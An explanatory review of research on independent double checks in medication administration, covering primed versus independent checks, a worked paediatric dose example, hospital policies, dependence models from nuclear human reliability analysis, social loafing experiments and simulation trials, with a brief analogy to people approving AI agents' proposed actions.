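# Independent double checks in medication safety and what they imply for approving AI agents' actions

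## What a double check is

In medication safety, a double check is a check of a medicine by two people before a patient receives it. The two are usually nurses, though one may be a pharmacist, and some hospitals let patients act as second checker for their own insulin injections. Hospitals around the world use double checks, especially for children and for drugs that do serious harm in the wrong amount, such as opioids and chemotherapy. They are mainly meant to catch medication administration errors, which are doses that depart from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Many hospitals ask for an independent double check, in which the second person works from the original order without knowing what the first person found. Much of the research focuses on this independence, because a second person who already has the answer may do little more than agree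 with it.

### From the order to the patient

PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides the path of a hospital dose into four stages. In ordering, a clinician chooses the medicine, dose, frequency and duration. In hospitals that still use paper, a clerk then transcribes the order, which means interpreting the handwriting. In dispensing, a pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs, and releases the right quantity in the right form. In administration, a nurse gives the medicine to the patient.

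A mistake at any stage can reach the bedside, where the nurse is often the last person who can stop it. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate of around 237 million medication errors a year in England, more than half of them made during administration itself. Most of the 237 million (72%) do no harm. The paper also cites error rates of 5.6% for oral doses and 35% for intravenous doses. A nurse often has to calculate, measure and mix an intravenous dose, and can make a mistake at each step.

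Nursing students learn to guard against all this with the "five rights": the right patient, drug, route, time and dose. StatPearls' *Nursing Rights of Medication Administration* (2023), a teaching text for clinicians, explains what each involves. The nurse asks patients for their full name and matches it to the wristband. She compares the name on the packet with the one on the order, since many drug names look or sound alike. She checks whether the medicine should go by mouth, into a muscle or into a vein, and gives it within half an hour of the intended time. She also checks the dose's units and decimal point, because a decimal point one place off changes the dose tenfold, and "mcg" (micrograms) is easy to misread as "mg" (milligrams), a unit a thousand times larger.

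Checking the patient, drug, route and time mostly means reading two things and seeing whether they match. The dose is different because the order may not give it as a finished number. For a child, the prescriber often writes an amount per kilogram of body weight, and somebody has to convert that into a volume of liquid in a syringe.

StatPearls reports no significant fall in error rates since nursing schools began to teach the five rights. A nurse can scan a wristband correctly and still treat the wrong patient if the patient is wearing someone else's. The five rights describe what should be true when a nurse gives a medicine, but not how the nurse can verify it. One way is to have a second person check. In a pharmacy, the second person often checks the medicine later and in a different area from where a colleague prepared it. On a ward, the nurse who prepared the dose usually calls a colleague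 over, and they look at the order, the bottle and the syringe together.

### Single, primed and independent checks

In a single check, one person does all the checking. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* also calls this a "self-check", in which a person confirms that she has completed a task accurately before she moves on. She has a duty to the patient to do this even when a colleague will check the work afterwards. How much the colleague's check adds depends on what information the two share.

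In a primed double check, the first person passes on information, such as the drug name or the calculated dose, that can influence the second. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Her colleague now knows which drug and dose he is supposed to see, and people tend to see what they expect, which is known as confirmation bias.

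In an independent double check, the second person works from the original order without knowing the first person's result. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) gives the example of a calculation that the second person does without knowing any earlier figure. In a chemotherapy example from ISMP, a pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order herself, and only then compares her figure with the product from the pharmacy. A 2026 systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse not look at the first nurse's verification until she has completed her own.

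A confirm-only check inspects a finished result and agrees or objects, without deriving the result again. Re-derivation means working out the correct result from the original source before comparing it with the proposed one. Primed checks tend to be confirm-only, and a proper independent check includes re-derivation, but an unprimed check can also be confirm-only. For example, a nurse might not tell her colleague what she calculated, but he might still glance at the syringe, think it looks about right, and sign without working out the dose himself.

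Clinicians use the term "double check" inconsistently. Pfeiffer (2020) lists several procedures that go by that name. One nurse may check a drug against the prescription twice, alone. Two nurses may check it one after the other, or together. Or one may read the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label, and then the second reads the label aloud while the first looks at the prescription. This last procedure involves two people and two passes, but each person hears what to expect before looking.

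Nurses differ on what a double check is. Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues (2013) reviewed 17 studies in *Double-checking medication administration* and found that only two defined the term. They also report a survey in which 34% of paediatric nurses described a double check as one nurse performing the task and the other checking her work, while 40% described two nurses working separately and then comparing answers. Nurses in both groups could truthfully record that they had double checked a dose, so a researcher can learn little from a signature in a chart about which kind of check took place. Ramasamy and colleagues also quote a hospital consultant who warned that in the first kind, if one person follows the other's calculation, "they will just follow the error".

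### A worked example

A child weighs 12 kg. The prescriber has ordered 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram, and the medicine is a liquid that holds 24 mg in each millilitre. The correct dose takes two steps:

- 12 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg
- 180 mg ÷ 24 mg/mL = 7.5 mL

The first nurse looks at the chart and reads the weight as 21 kg, with the two digits swapped. From there she does everything correctly:

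- 21 kg × 15 mg/kg = 315 mg
- 315 mg ÷ 24 mg/mL = 13.1 mL

She draws up 13.1 mL, which is 75% more than the child should have, and calls a colleague.

Suppose the colleague is a careful confirm-only checker. The first nurse shows him her working: 21 kilos, 15 milligrams per kilo, 315 milligrams, 13.1 millilitres. He sees that the order calls for 15 mg/kg and that the bottle has the right name and strength. He multiplies 21 by 15 on his own calculator and gets 315, then divides by 24 and gets 13.1. The syringe plunger stands at 13.1. Everything agrees, so he signs. But each number he tested came from the same misreading, so the numbers were bound to agree with one another.

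A checker who re-derives the dose starts from the chart and does not ask for the first nurse's working. She reads the weight, 12 kg, multiplies it by 15 mg/kg to get 180 mg, divides by 24 mg/mL and writes down 7.5 mL. She then looks at the syringe, which holds 13.1 mL. She does not need to know yet which figure is wrong, because the mismatch is reason enough for both nurses to go back to the chart, where they find the error in the weight.

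The confirm-only checker repeated the calculation with the inputs his colleague gave him, which would have exposed an arithmetic error but not a misreading. He would still have reached 13.1 mL if the first nurse had hidden her answer and told him only the weight ("He's 21 kilos, can you work it out?"), and they might both have felt surer of it. An instruction to "repeat the calculation" therefore protects the child from a misreading only if the second person also goes back to the source of the numbers.

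Re-derivation is only as good as the source it starts from. If somebody had written 21 kg on the chart, the re-deriving nurse would also have arrived at 13.1 mL. To catch that, she would have to look at the child and doubt the number, or weigh the child. ISMP includes a question of this kind in its list for second checkers, namely whether the dose is appropriate for the patient given weight, age and laboratory results. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service treats clinical safety as a separate check and leaves it outside its guidance. Mistakes about weight are common enough to make the example realistic. *A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* cites earlier studies in which weight-related errors made up more than 30% of dosing errors in children.

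### Where the practice came from and what hospitals require

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces double checking to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering. Engineers add a second component that does the same job, so that the system still works if the first one fails. A second nurse was meant to provide the same backup. Westbrook, who directs a centre for health systems and safety research at Macquarie University, adds that nobody tested at the bedside whether the principle worked for people as it did for machines. Her article is an opinion piece against compulsory double checking, and it cites no source for the 1960s origin.

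Halligan and colleagues found little documentation of how double checking took hold in the United Kingdom. They understand that many hospital trusts, which run National Health Service hospitals, adopted it over the past 25 to 30 years after people investigating particular errors recommended it. No regulation required trusts to do so in general. The former nursing regulator and, later, the Royal College of Nursing both maintained that nurses had no regulatory duty to double check except where a medicine needs a complex calculation. Each trust therefore wrote its own rules. Halligan and colleagues suspect that trusts added drugs to their lists in response to individual errors, so that a nurse's mistake with an intravenous fluid would lead the trust to add intravenous fluids.

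To see what the rules had become, they sent Freedom of Information requests to 118 acute trusts in September 2023. Ninety-four replied, and 82 sent policies from which the researchers could extract what they needed. All 82 trusts required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where the second person also serves to deter theft. Beyond that the trusts diverged:

| Medicines for which a trust required a double check | Share of 82 trusts |
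|---|---|
| Controlled drugs (some or all) | 100% |
| Medicines that need a complex calculation | 78% |
| Medicines for children | 78% |
| Intravenous medicines | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cell-killing drugs | 59% |
| Intravenous fluids | 38% |

The categories are looser than they look. Few trusts explained what made a calculation complex, and some counted as children only patients under 12.

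About two thirds of the trusts (65%) referred to one or more of the five rights and required two registered practitioners to check each of them. Fifty-two trusts (63%) required the check to be independent, but only 21 (26%) gave any further detail on how to do a double check or why independence matters. At least 31 trusts therefore required independence without explaining it in the documents they sent. The true number may be somewhat lower, because some trusts seem to have sent only part of their paperwork and the researchers did not receive every appendix. One of the better policies required anyone asked to check a colleague's calculation to do it themselves before confirming the answer. That rule would have saved the child in the example, provided that the second checker also read the weight for herself.

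Vague wording can leave managers and nurses with different ideas of what a second signature confirms. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English trusts, describes one trust where managers meant the signature to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. At another trust, staff had to double check every stage from the cupboard to the bedside, and admitted that this was not always practical.

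A clear policy would not be enough, because nurses on busy wards rarely manage a fully independent check, and much of what goes wrong lies in how they ask for one. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed medication safety officers, who encourage staff to report medication incidents and learn from them. One officer thought that nurses in their own trust did carry out the second check, but that the first nurse often opened with "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" The first question names the drug and invites a yes, whereas the colleague has to read the label to answer the second. Even then, the colleague would still have to read the order to learn whether this patient should have morphine and how much.

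People who supervise an AI agent face a similar choice between confirming and finding out. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Some agents stop before an action and show a person an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse it. By then the proposal is already complete, including which files a command will delete or where a message will go, just as the syringe is already full when the second nurse arrives. The person can read the proposal, find nothing wrong and allow it, as the confirming nurse did with the 13.1 mL. Or they can return to the task they gave the agent, work out what the action should be, and then look at the proposal. It is an open question how closely approvers resemble the confirming nurse, and whether working out the action first would catch enough bad actions to be worth the time.

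## What independence should add, and what laboratory experiments find

The case for a second checker rests on a multiplication. An error gets past a pair only if both people miss it, and the chance of that is:

first person's miss rate × second person's miss rate among the errors the first person missed

If two people each miss 30% of errors when working alone, and the second is as likely to spot an error the first missed as any other error, both will miss 9% of errors (30% of 30%). The pair therefore detects 91%, compared with 70% for one person. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, makes the same calculation and adds a third person, who would raise the detection rate to 97.3%.

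With medicines, the first person's "miss" is usually the error itself, as when a nurse draws up the wrong dose and a colleague doesn't catch it. If nurses got 5 doses in 100 wrong and their colleagues missed 30% of those, 1.5 doses in 100 would still be wrong when they reached the patient. The 30% has to be how often people miss a wrong dose that a colleague has already prepared, because a nurse who is excellent at working out doses on her own may still pass a full syringe that looks about right.

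Dependence is how much more likely the second checker is to miss an error because the first one missed it. With no dependence, the pair in the example finds 91% of errors. With complete dependence, the second checker misses every error the first one missed, so the pair finds 70%, the same as one person would find in half the staff time.

### How much dependence to assume

Operators in a nuclear power plant check one another's work, so analysts who estimate the risk of an accident have to put a number on the dependence between them. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) told analysts to use records of people doing both tasks many times under the right conditions, where these exist, and count how often the second task fails after the first has failed. Such counts are rare, so the handbook also describes five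 levels of dependence for analysts to choose from by judgement. Swain and Guttmann wrote that it is "most unusual" for two equally skilled people to have no dependence between them. They did not expect complete dependence between a worker and a checker either, and thought that most real cases fall in between.

Each level has an equation, and Yang and Park (2026) reprint all five from the handbook's 1983 edition in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, N is the share of errors that the second person would miss if the first had no influence on her.

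| Dependence | Second person's miss rate for errors the first missed | The same, if N is 30% | Errors the pair finds, if each person misses 30% | Errors that get past both, if each person misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 91% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 33.5% | 90% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 40% | 88% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 65% | 80.5% | 1 in 200 |
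| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% | 1 in 100 |

In the equations for moderate dependence, one in seven of the first person's misses is impossible for the second person to catch, and she is as likely to catch each of the other six as if she were working independently. At high dependence, half of the misses are impossible for her to catch.

When both people are bad at the task, moderate dependence lowers the detection rate only from 91% to 88%. Dependence matters more when both are good at it, because it then accounts for nearly all the errors that get past both of them. Two people who each miss 1% of errors would together miss 1 in 10,000 if they worked independently, but they miss about 15 times as many with moderate dependence and about 50 times as many with high dependence. Swain and Guttmann told analysts to be suspicious whenever their calculations gave a tiny chance that one person would make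 an error and a checker would miss it.

The equations also imply that even a second person who never made errors when working independently would catch at most 95% of the first person's errors at low dependence, 86% at moderate and 50% at high. The claim that double checks catch 95% of errors therefore assumes that dependence is low or absent and that the second checker almost never makes errors.

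The fractions (1/20, 1/7 and 1/2) have no documented basis, according to Yang and Park. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt at a revision with data from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they measured how often students who failed the first action also failed the second, and compared this with a standard error rate. The estimated degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where the handbook's moderate level is 14% and its high level is 50%. But each estimate rests on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions went wrong. The same student also did both actions, so no second person was checking. The table shows how the benefit shrinks as dependence grows, but a hospital cannot use it to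 find out how dependent its own nurses' checks are.

### Why two people miss the same error

Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibility. By those standards, when a nurse calls another nurse over to check a syringe she has just filled, the check is unlikely to be independent.

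The most direct cause of dependence is information that one person passes to the other. In the example of the 12 kg child, the colleague who heard "21 kilos" had a 100% miss rate for the misread weight, but probably a low miss rate for a slip in the multiplication. The same two nurses can therefore have complete dependence for one kind of error and very little for another, and a single figure for the pair hides this difference.

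Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, make a similar distinction for nuclear operators. They trace dependence between errors to mindset, meaning a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. They see no reason to expect another error from an operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button. They do expect one from an operator who has misunderstood the situation, unless new information makes her reconsider. A long gap or a change of crew may not be enough, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. Whaley and Kelly offer this as something for analysts to consider, and say that much of it is new and has not been evaluated for use in standard risk models. Still, it fits the double-check case of the misread weight, which a fresh look at the chart would have corrected.

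Two people can also rely on the same faulty source, such as a chart with the wrong weight, and hiding the first person's result from the second does not prevent this.

Two checkers can also miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose each checker misses 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, and that half of all errors are hard. Each checker's overall miss rate is still 30%. Two people who work without influencing each other will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The pair therefore finds 87% of errors instead of the 91% expected if their misses were independent, which is slightly worse than the table gives for moderate dependence. Drug names that look alike could produce such hard errors.

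The remaining cause is that people may try less hard when they know somebody else has done the work or is about to do it.

### Less effort when two people share a task

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when they did it with others. According to the research that Cymek reviews, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own contribution only duplicates someone else's. All three conditions can apply when a second person signs a medicine chart.

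People also sometimes do better at simple, familiar tasks when someone else is present, and they sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner. According to Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002), psychologists used the first effect to explain why pairs do better and social loafing to explain why they do worse, while some books on industrial safety warned that double checking could be hazardous in inspection work.

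Loafing has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a second person. If the two people who each miss 30% of errors when alone both slacken but remain independent, the pair does no better than one of them working alone only when each misses about 55%. If only the second person slackens, the pair still does at least as well as the first person would have done alone. It is more worrying if the first person also relaxes because a check is coming.

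Both people put in less effort in a 2016 experiment. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 volunteers, almost all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The volunteers had to change the coolant, order chemicals using mental arithmetic, and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings and compare them with it. Some volunteers worked alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring with the person at the next workstation, and knew that the experimenters would judge only the team's result.

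Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people who thought they were sharing the work checked 85. At least one partner in each pair checked 125 on average, but the difference between 125 and 112 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Two independent people who each checked as much as the solo volunteers would have covered about 137, so on these averages loafing removed roughly half of the gain expected from a second person. The automated system never made a mistake in the experiment, so Cymek and colleagues could not measure how many errors people caught. The task resembles supervising an AI agent more than checking insulin, since people were inspecting the output of a machine that was nearly always right while doing other tasks.

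Cymek describes two aviation studies in which two-person crews similarly detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Neither study measured each person's effort, so attributing the result to social loafing is only a guess.

### When the second person cannot see the first one's result

In these monitoring tasks, two people watch the same thing at the same time. A pharmacist checking a colleague's prescription, or a nurse checking a syringe, usually works after the first person has finished, so the first person's result can be hidden from the checker or shown to them.

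Cymek and Manzey had tested both arrangements in 2022, again with volunteers who did several tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of chemical products. When the second inspector could not see the first one's verdicts, neither reduced their effort. When second inspectors could see the verdicts, and the verdicts were highly reliable, they checked much less than people working alone and found fewer defects. They did not spend the time they saved on the tasks that were theirs alone. In both versions, first inspectors kept up their effort, and the pair together still found more defects than one person.

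Those volunteers did several tasks at once, and Cymek wanted to know whether the result would hold for people with only one. Her 2024 paper reports two experiments modelled on mammogram screening, where in many programmes two radiologists examine each mammogram one after the other. Volunteers aged 20 to 40 searched 320 noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 32 images contained an E. Each image stayed blurred except under a small window that the volunteer moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the image each person looked at and for how long. The images came in sets of four, and a frame around them turned yellow and then pink if the volunteer took longer than about nine seconds an image.

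In the first experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 were first inspectors and about 20 were second inspectors, who could not see the first inspectors' marks. Each first inspector logged in together with a second inspector, who waited about eight minutes for the first batch of images to arrive. The computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards.

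She had predicted that both inspectors would loaf, but neither did. First inspectors, second inspectors and people working alone all looked at between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, and spent similar amounts of time. The differences in what they found could have been due to chance. Together, the pairs found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for people alone. They also made more false marks, 3.0 in the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for people alone.

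Two independent people who each find 39.8% of targets should find 63.7% between them. (Cymek prints 64.9%, but her formula gives 63.7%.) The pairs therefore did better than independence predicts, which is odd, because partners who exchanged no information could hardly have helped each other. Most of the difference arises because people in pairs found more targets individually. First inspectors found 4.47 of the nine targets in each quarter of the experiment and second inspectors found 4.10, while people working alone found 3.58. At those higher rates, independence predicts 72.6%. The pairs fell slightly short of that, roughly as one would expect from two people who work separately and find some of the same targets hard. With 20 people per group, the experiment is too small to show whether being in a team made people search better or the solo group just happened to be weaker.

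The pairs also spent nearly twice as long on each image, a combined 15.3 seconds against 8.0 for one inspector. Cymek thinks the volunteers would have found more targets under less time pressure, so some of the pairs' advantage may come from the extra time rather than the extra person. She did not test one inspector with double the time, which is the comparison a hospital would want when deciding whether to give one nurse longer or call a second.

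### When the second person can see it

For the second experiment, Cymek recruited new volunteers and analyzed data from 19 in each group. This time the second inspector saw red squares around the places that the first inspector had supposedly marked, and she could remove those marks or add her own. A script actually made the marks. In the first 240 images it marked every E and nothing else, so the second inspector seemed to have an excellent partner. The last 80 images contained nine more Es, and the script marked none of them. Cymek meant this to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

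| Second experiment, averages | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last 80 images (of 9) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False marks in the whole experiment | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. But people working alone fell between the two groups and did not differ reliably from either, so the gap may come as much from first inspectors trying harder as from second inspectors trying less. Cymek suggests that people put in more effort when they know a colleague will see their marks. Second inspectors also agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though the difference just missed significance. She takes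 this as a sign that second inspectors knowingly changed their approach.

They were also much more reluctant to mark anything, and made significantly fewer false marks than either of the other groups. This is unsurprising, since they had watched a partner get everything right for 240 images. It could also be a problem, if a second checker who almost never raises a false alarm has become unwilling to raise any alarm.

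The last 80 images bear most closely on double checks, because in them the first person had missed targets that the second could still catch. Second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, almost as many as the 3.21 that people working alone found. Seeing flawless marks for the first three quarters of the experiment had therefore not made them noticeably worse than solo inspectors. They even searched slightly more of each image at the end, probably because they had started to notice Es that their partner had left unmarked. With 19 people per group, however, Cymek could easily have missed a moderate decline.

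The pairs found 67.3% of the targets in those last images, more than two independent people would be predicted to find. Cymek's prediction is 62.8%, based on the solo volunteers' average over all 320 images. Their average in the last 80 was lower, which gives a prediction of 58.6%. Cymek calculated the pairs' result by adding the targets found by a real first inspector to those found by a second inspector who had never seen that person's marks. In the last 80 images, both inspectors searched unmarked pictures. The comparison therefore shows that a good partner's track record did little to weaken the second person's search, but it cannot show what happens when a second person looks at a real colleague's mistakes.

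A more serious gap is that second inspectors saw missing squares but never misplaced ones. A nurse who sees "13.1 mL" and a syringe filled to 13.1 mL is in the position of an inspector who sees a red square around an F. The experiment didn't test whether an inspector would remove that square.

The reliability of the partner may matter as much as the visibility of the marks. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had already done so. The later checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors if the earlier one had been highly reliable, but not if the earlier one had been less reliable. In a study of ultrasonic images of a copper component, Bertović told some second inspectors that their partner was very experienced. This made no difference to what they found, perhaps because the partner detected only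 66% of the flaws and the inspectors could see that many had been missed. The work of a nurse who rarely makes mistakes may thus get the lightest check.

### Other industries

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for every quantitative study of two-person checking outside healthcare. They found only nine, most of fair quality. Two dealt with aviation, three with chemical manufacturing tasks, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

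That seems to conflict with Cymek's results, published a year later, in which pairs found nearly 80% more targets than individuals. The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference. Her solo inspectors missed about 60% of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. In the chemical-plant monitoring study, people working alone already checked 78% of the diagnoses, and one diligent person could have checked them all. A study can also fail to show a benefit because it is too small. Pairs in the monitoring study checked 125 diagnoses against 112 for individuals, but 36 volunteers were too few to tell whether that difference was real. Nine studies without a significant advantage are a good reason to doubt that a second person brings anything like the jump from 70% to 91%, but they are weaker evidence that a second person adds nothing.

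Some of the same researchers have since compared independent and collaborative checking. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether either kind of pair would have beaten one person. People were also more accurate when they only had to match one thing against another than when they had to analyse and combine information, which suggests that checking which patient a drug is for may be easier than checking a calculated dose. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

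Evidence from real screening weakly supports the same conclusion. Cymek cites a Dutch study of mammograms in which radiologists detected slightly more cancers, but also raised slightly more false alarms, when the second radiologist could not see the first one's reading.

### From images to doses

Laboratory tasks such as searching for the letter E can show how people behave when they know that someone else is doing the same job. In both the chemical and the image experiments, inspectors who could not see each other's results worked as hard as people on their own. This is laboratory evidence against the objection that nurses doing an independent double check might each rely on the other. When second inspectors could see a reliable partner's results, they checked much less if they had several tasks, but the drop was small and uncertain if they had only one.

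Cymek concludes that a second person is most useful where individuals perform far below the desired level, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and where nobody has competing tasks. Dose checking easily meets the second condition, because a false alarm only sends two nurses back to the chart for a minute, whereas in breast screening it can send a healthy woman for further tests. A ward is least likely to meet the third condition, so the chemical experiments, in which participants had several tasks at once, may be a better guide to nurses than the image search.

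The volunteers also differed from nurses. They were strangers to each other, sat behind partitions and spent about an hour on the task for €20. Nurses know whom they are checking and may have reasons not to challenge that colleague. Cymek expects that loafing could be greater in the field, where people feel less observed than in a laboratory.

The largest difference between the image-search experiments and a bedside check is whether the second person has the original source. An inspector always has the original image, even if a partner has marked it, and searching all of it is close to re-derivation. A nurse doing a confirm-only check often can't do the same, because she may have the syringe and vial but not the order. The modest loss of effort in the image search may therefore understate what happens at the bedside.

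For the same reason, none of these experiments measures the rate needed for the multiplication, which is how often a second nurse misses a wrong dose that a colleague has already worked out and shown her. To measure it, researchers have to present nurses with wrong doses and count how many the nurses miss, as they have done in simulations, including a trial published in 2026.

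## Trials in which nurses look for planted errors

An observer on a ward can count the errors that reach patients by comparing each dose a nurse gives with the order. She usually can't tell how many other errors the nurses caught, so she can't calculate the detection rate, which is the share of all errors that the nurses caught. In a simulation trial, researchers plant the errors themselves and watch nurses prepare medicines for a mannequin. They might put the wrong vial in the drug cabinet, or write a dose on the chart that is too large for the child. If they plant 40 errors and the nurses catch 30, the detection rate is 75%.

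Cleveland Clinic's *CNS studies insulin double checking procedure* describes a trial without planted errors, which Mary Beth Modic led on real wards and published in 2016. On three medical and two surgical units, the researchers randomly assigned nurses either to the hospital's usual procedure, which had no double check, or to a seven-step routine for preparing insulin that began with asking a colleague for an independent double check. The researchers analysed nurses in their assigned groups, even if some skipped steps. A trial like this can show whether introducing the routine reduces the number of insulin errors that reach patients, given that some nurses will ignore it. It can't show what share of wrong doses a second nurse catches, because nobody knows how many wrong doses there were.

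Both kinds of trial are rare. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for hospital studies of any design and found 13. Two were ordinary randomised trials and one was a randomised simulation. They concluded there was too little evidence to say that double checks prevent more errors than single checks.

### Two small trials

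*Medication errors in children* (Alsulami, 2013) describes a simulation at a children's hospital in Derby. Twenty-one nurses prepared medicines for dummy patients, alone on one day and with a colleague on another. Each patient's case contained one to three problems that a careful nurse should notice. A six-year-old girl was due a dose of paracetamol, but the front of her chart recorded a dose given two hours earlier. A five-month-old baby was prescribed an intravenous antibiotic at the dose for the rectal form. A ten-year-old boy with a penicillin allergy was due cefuroxime, a related antibiotic, which a nurse should not give without asking the doctor.

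Nurses working alone caught 49 of 76 problems (64%), and pairs caught 37 of 42 (88%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), and pairs took about as long as single nurses. The result for pairs is also close to the 87% expected from two nurses who each catch 64% independently. But the trial was small, and no nurse saw the same problems twice, so part of the gap may come from one set of cases being easier than the other. The investigators also told nurses how they had done after each session, which would have helped them in the next one.

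Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) ran the randomised simulation that Koyama and colleagues found. Forty-three pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses looked after a simulated adult with sepsis, and the researchers assigned each pair at random to single checking or double checking. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. ISMP gives the detection rates for each:

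| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

Most nurses missed the wrong dose, which took a calculation to spot, even when they had a colleague to help. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs would have given the wrong amount.

PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* calls the trial's effect on the dose error "less pronounced". The gain was smaller in percentage points (24 against 46 for the wrong vial), but detection of the dose error rose nearly fourfold, while detection of the wrong vial did not even double. Both descriptions are based on only a few nurses. If the 43 pairs were split as evenly as possible, 9% means two pairs out of 22 and 33% means seven out of 21, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in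 100. The result for the wrong vial is much less likely to be due to chance. In *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, Berdot and Sabatier also took the trial as a sign that double checks seem to work, and asked for studies with more statistical power.

Douglass's pairs did better than two independent nurses would be expected to do. Multiplying the single-check miss rates predicts that such a pair would find the wrong vial 79% of the time and the wrong dose 17% of the time. The small sample may explain the difference, or the nurses may have helped each other by talking. If neither nurse has made up her mind, a question from one ("does that look like a lot to you?") can prompt the other to look again. In the rail experiment by McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, however, pairs who worked separately were more accurate.

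### What the second checker looks at

A second nurse can be fully independent and still miss an error because she never looks at what is wrong. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) describes an experiment by White and colleagues (2010) in which nurses gave chemotherapy in a realistic simulation of an outpatient clinic. For the second check, they used one of two checklists. One contained general instructions, such as to check the medication label against the original order. The other listed exactly which items on the label and the order to compare.

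According to ISMP, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80% when it did. These figures directly measure how often the second person misses an error. A reminder to "think critically" and remember the five rights made almost no difference. The detailed checklist also did not help nurses find mistakes in programming the infusion pump, so a specific prompt does not guarantee that a checker will spot the error it is meant to catch.

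White's experiment compared two kinds of second check and had no group of nurses checking alone, so it can't show what a second nurse adds. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. Hannou and colleagues studied what staff do when nobody gives them a checklist. They set up a training room at Lausanne University Hospital, in a geriatric department that requires an independent double check for every opioid dose. Eighty-six pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants or doctors had to give morphine to a mannequin representing a man with pain after a hip replacement. The order was for 3 mg by mouth, which is 0.3 mL of a solution containing 10 mg per millilitre.

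Hannou and colleagues built four errors into the room, all based on incidents in the department:

- The name and date of birth on the wristband differed slightly from those in the record.
- The cabinet did not contain the prescribed solution. It held an oral solution a tenth as strong, and an injectable one of the right strength.
- The open bottle was past its expiry date.
- The patient's record listed an opioid allergy.

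Between 55% and 63% of the pairs noticed each error. The researchers also scored the double check on seven items: whether the pair checked each of the five rights independently, whether they used the original prescription and the drug itself, and whether they spoke clearly and aloud. The median pair did one of the seven. The dose was the most common item, checked by 48% of pairs. Only 29% used the original prescription and the drug, and 24% checked the patient's identity.

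Fifty-two pairs noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match, but only 21 checked the patient's identity as part of the double check, so at least 31 must have noticed at some other point. One item in the score is flawed, because a nurse who reads her findings aloud may prime her colleague. Even without that item, most pairs did very little of the check that their department required, although they had been briefed on the session's objectives and two assessors were watching.

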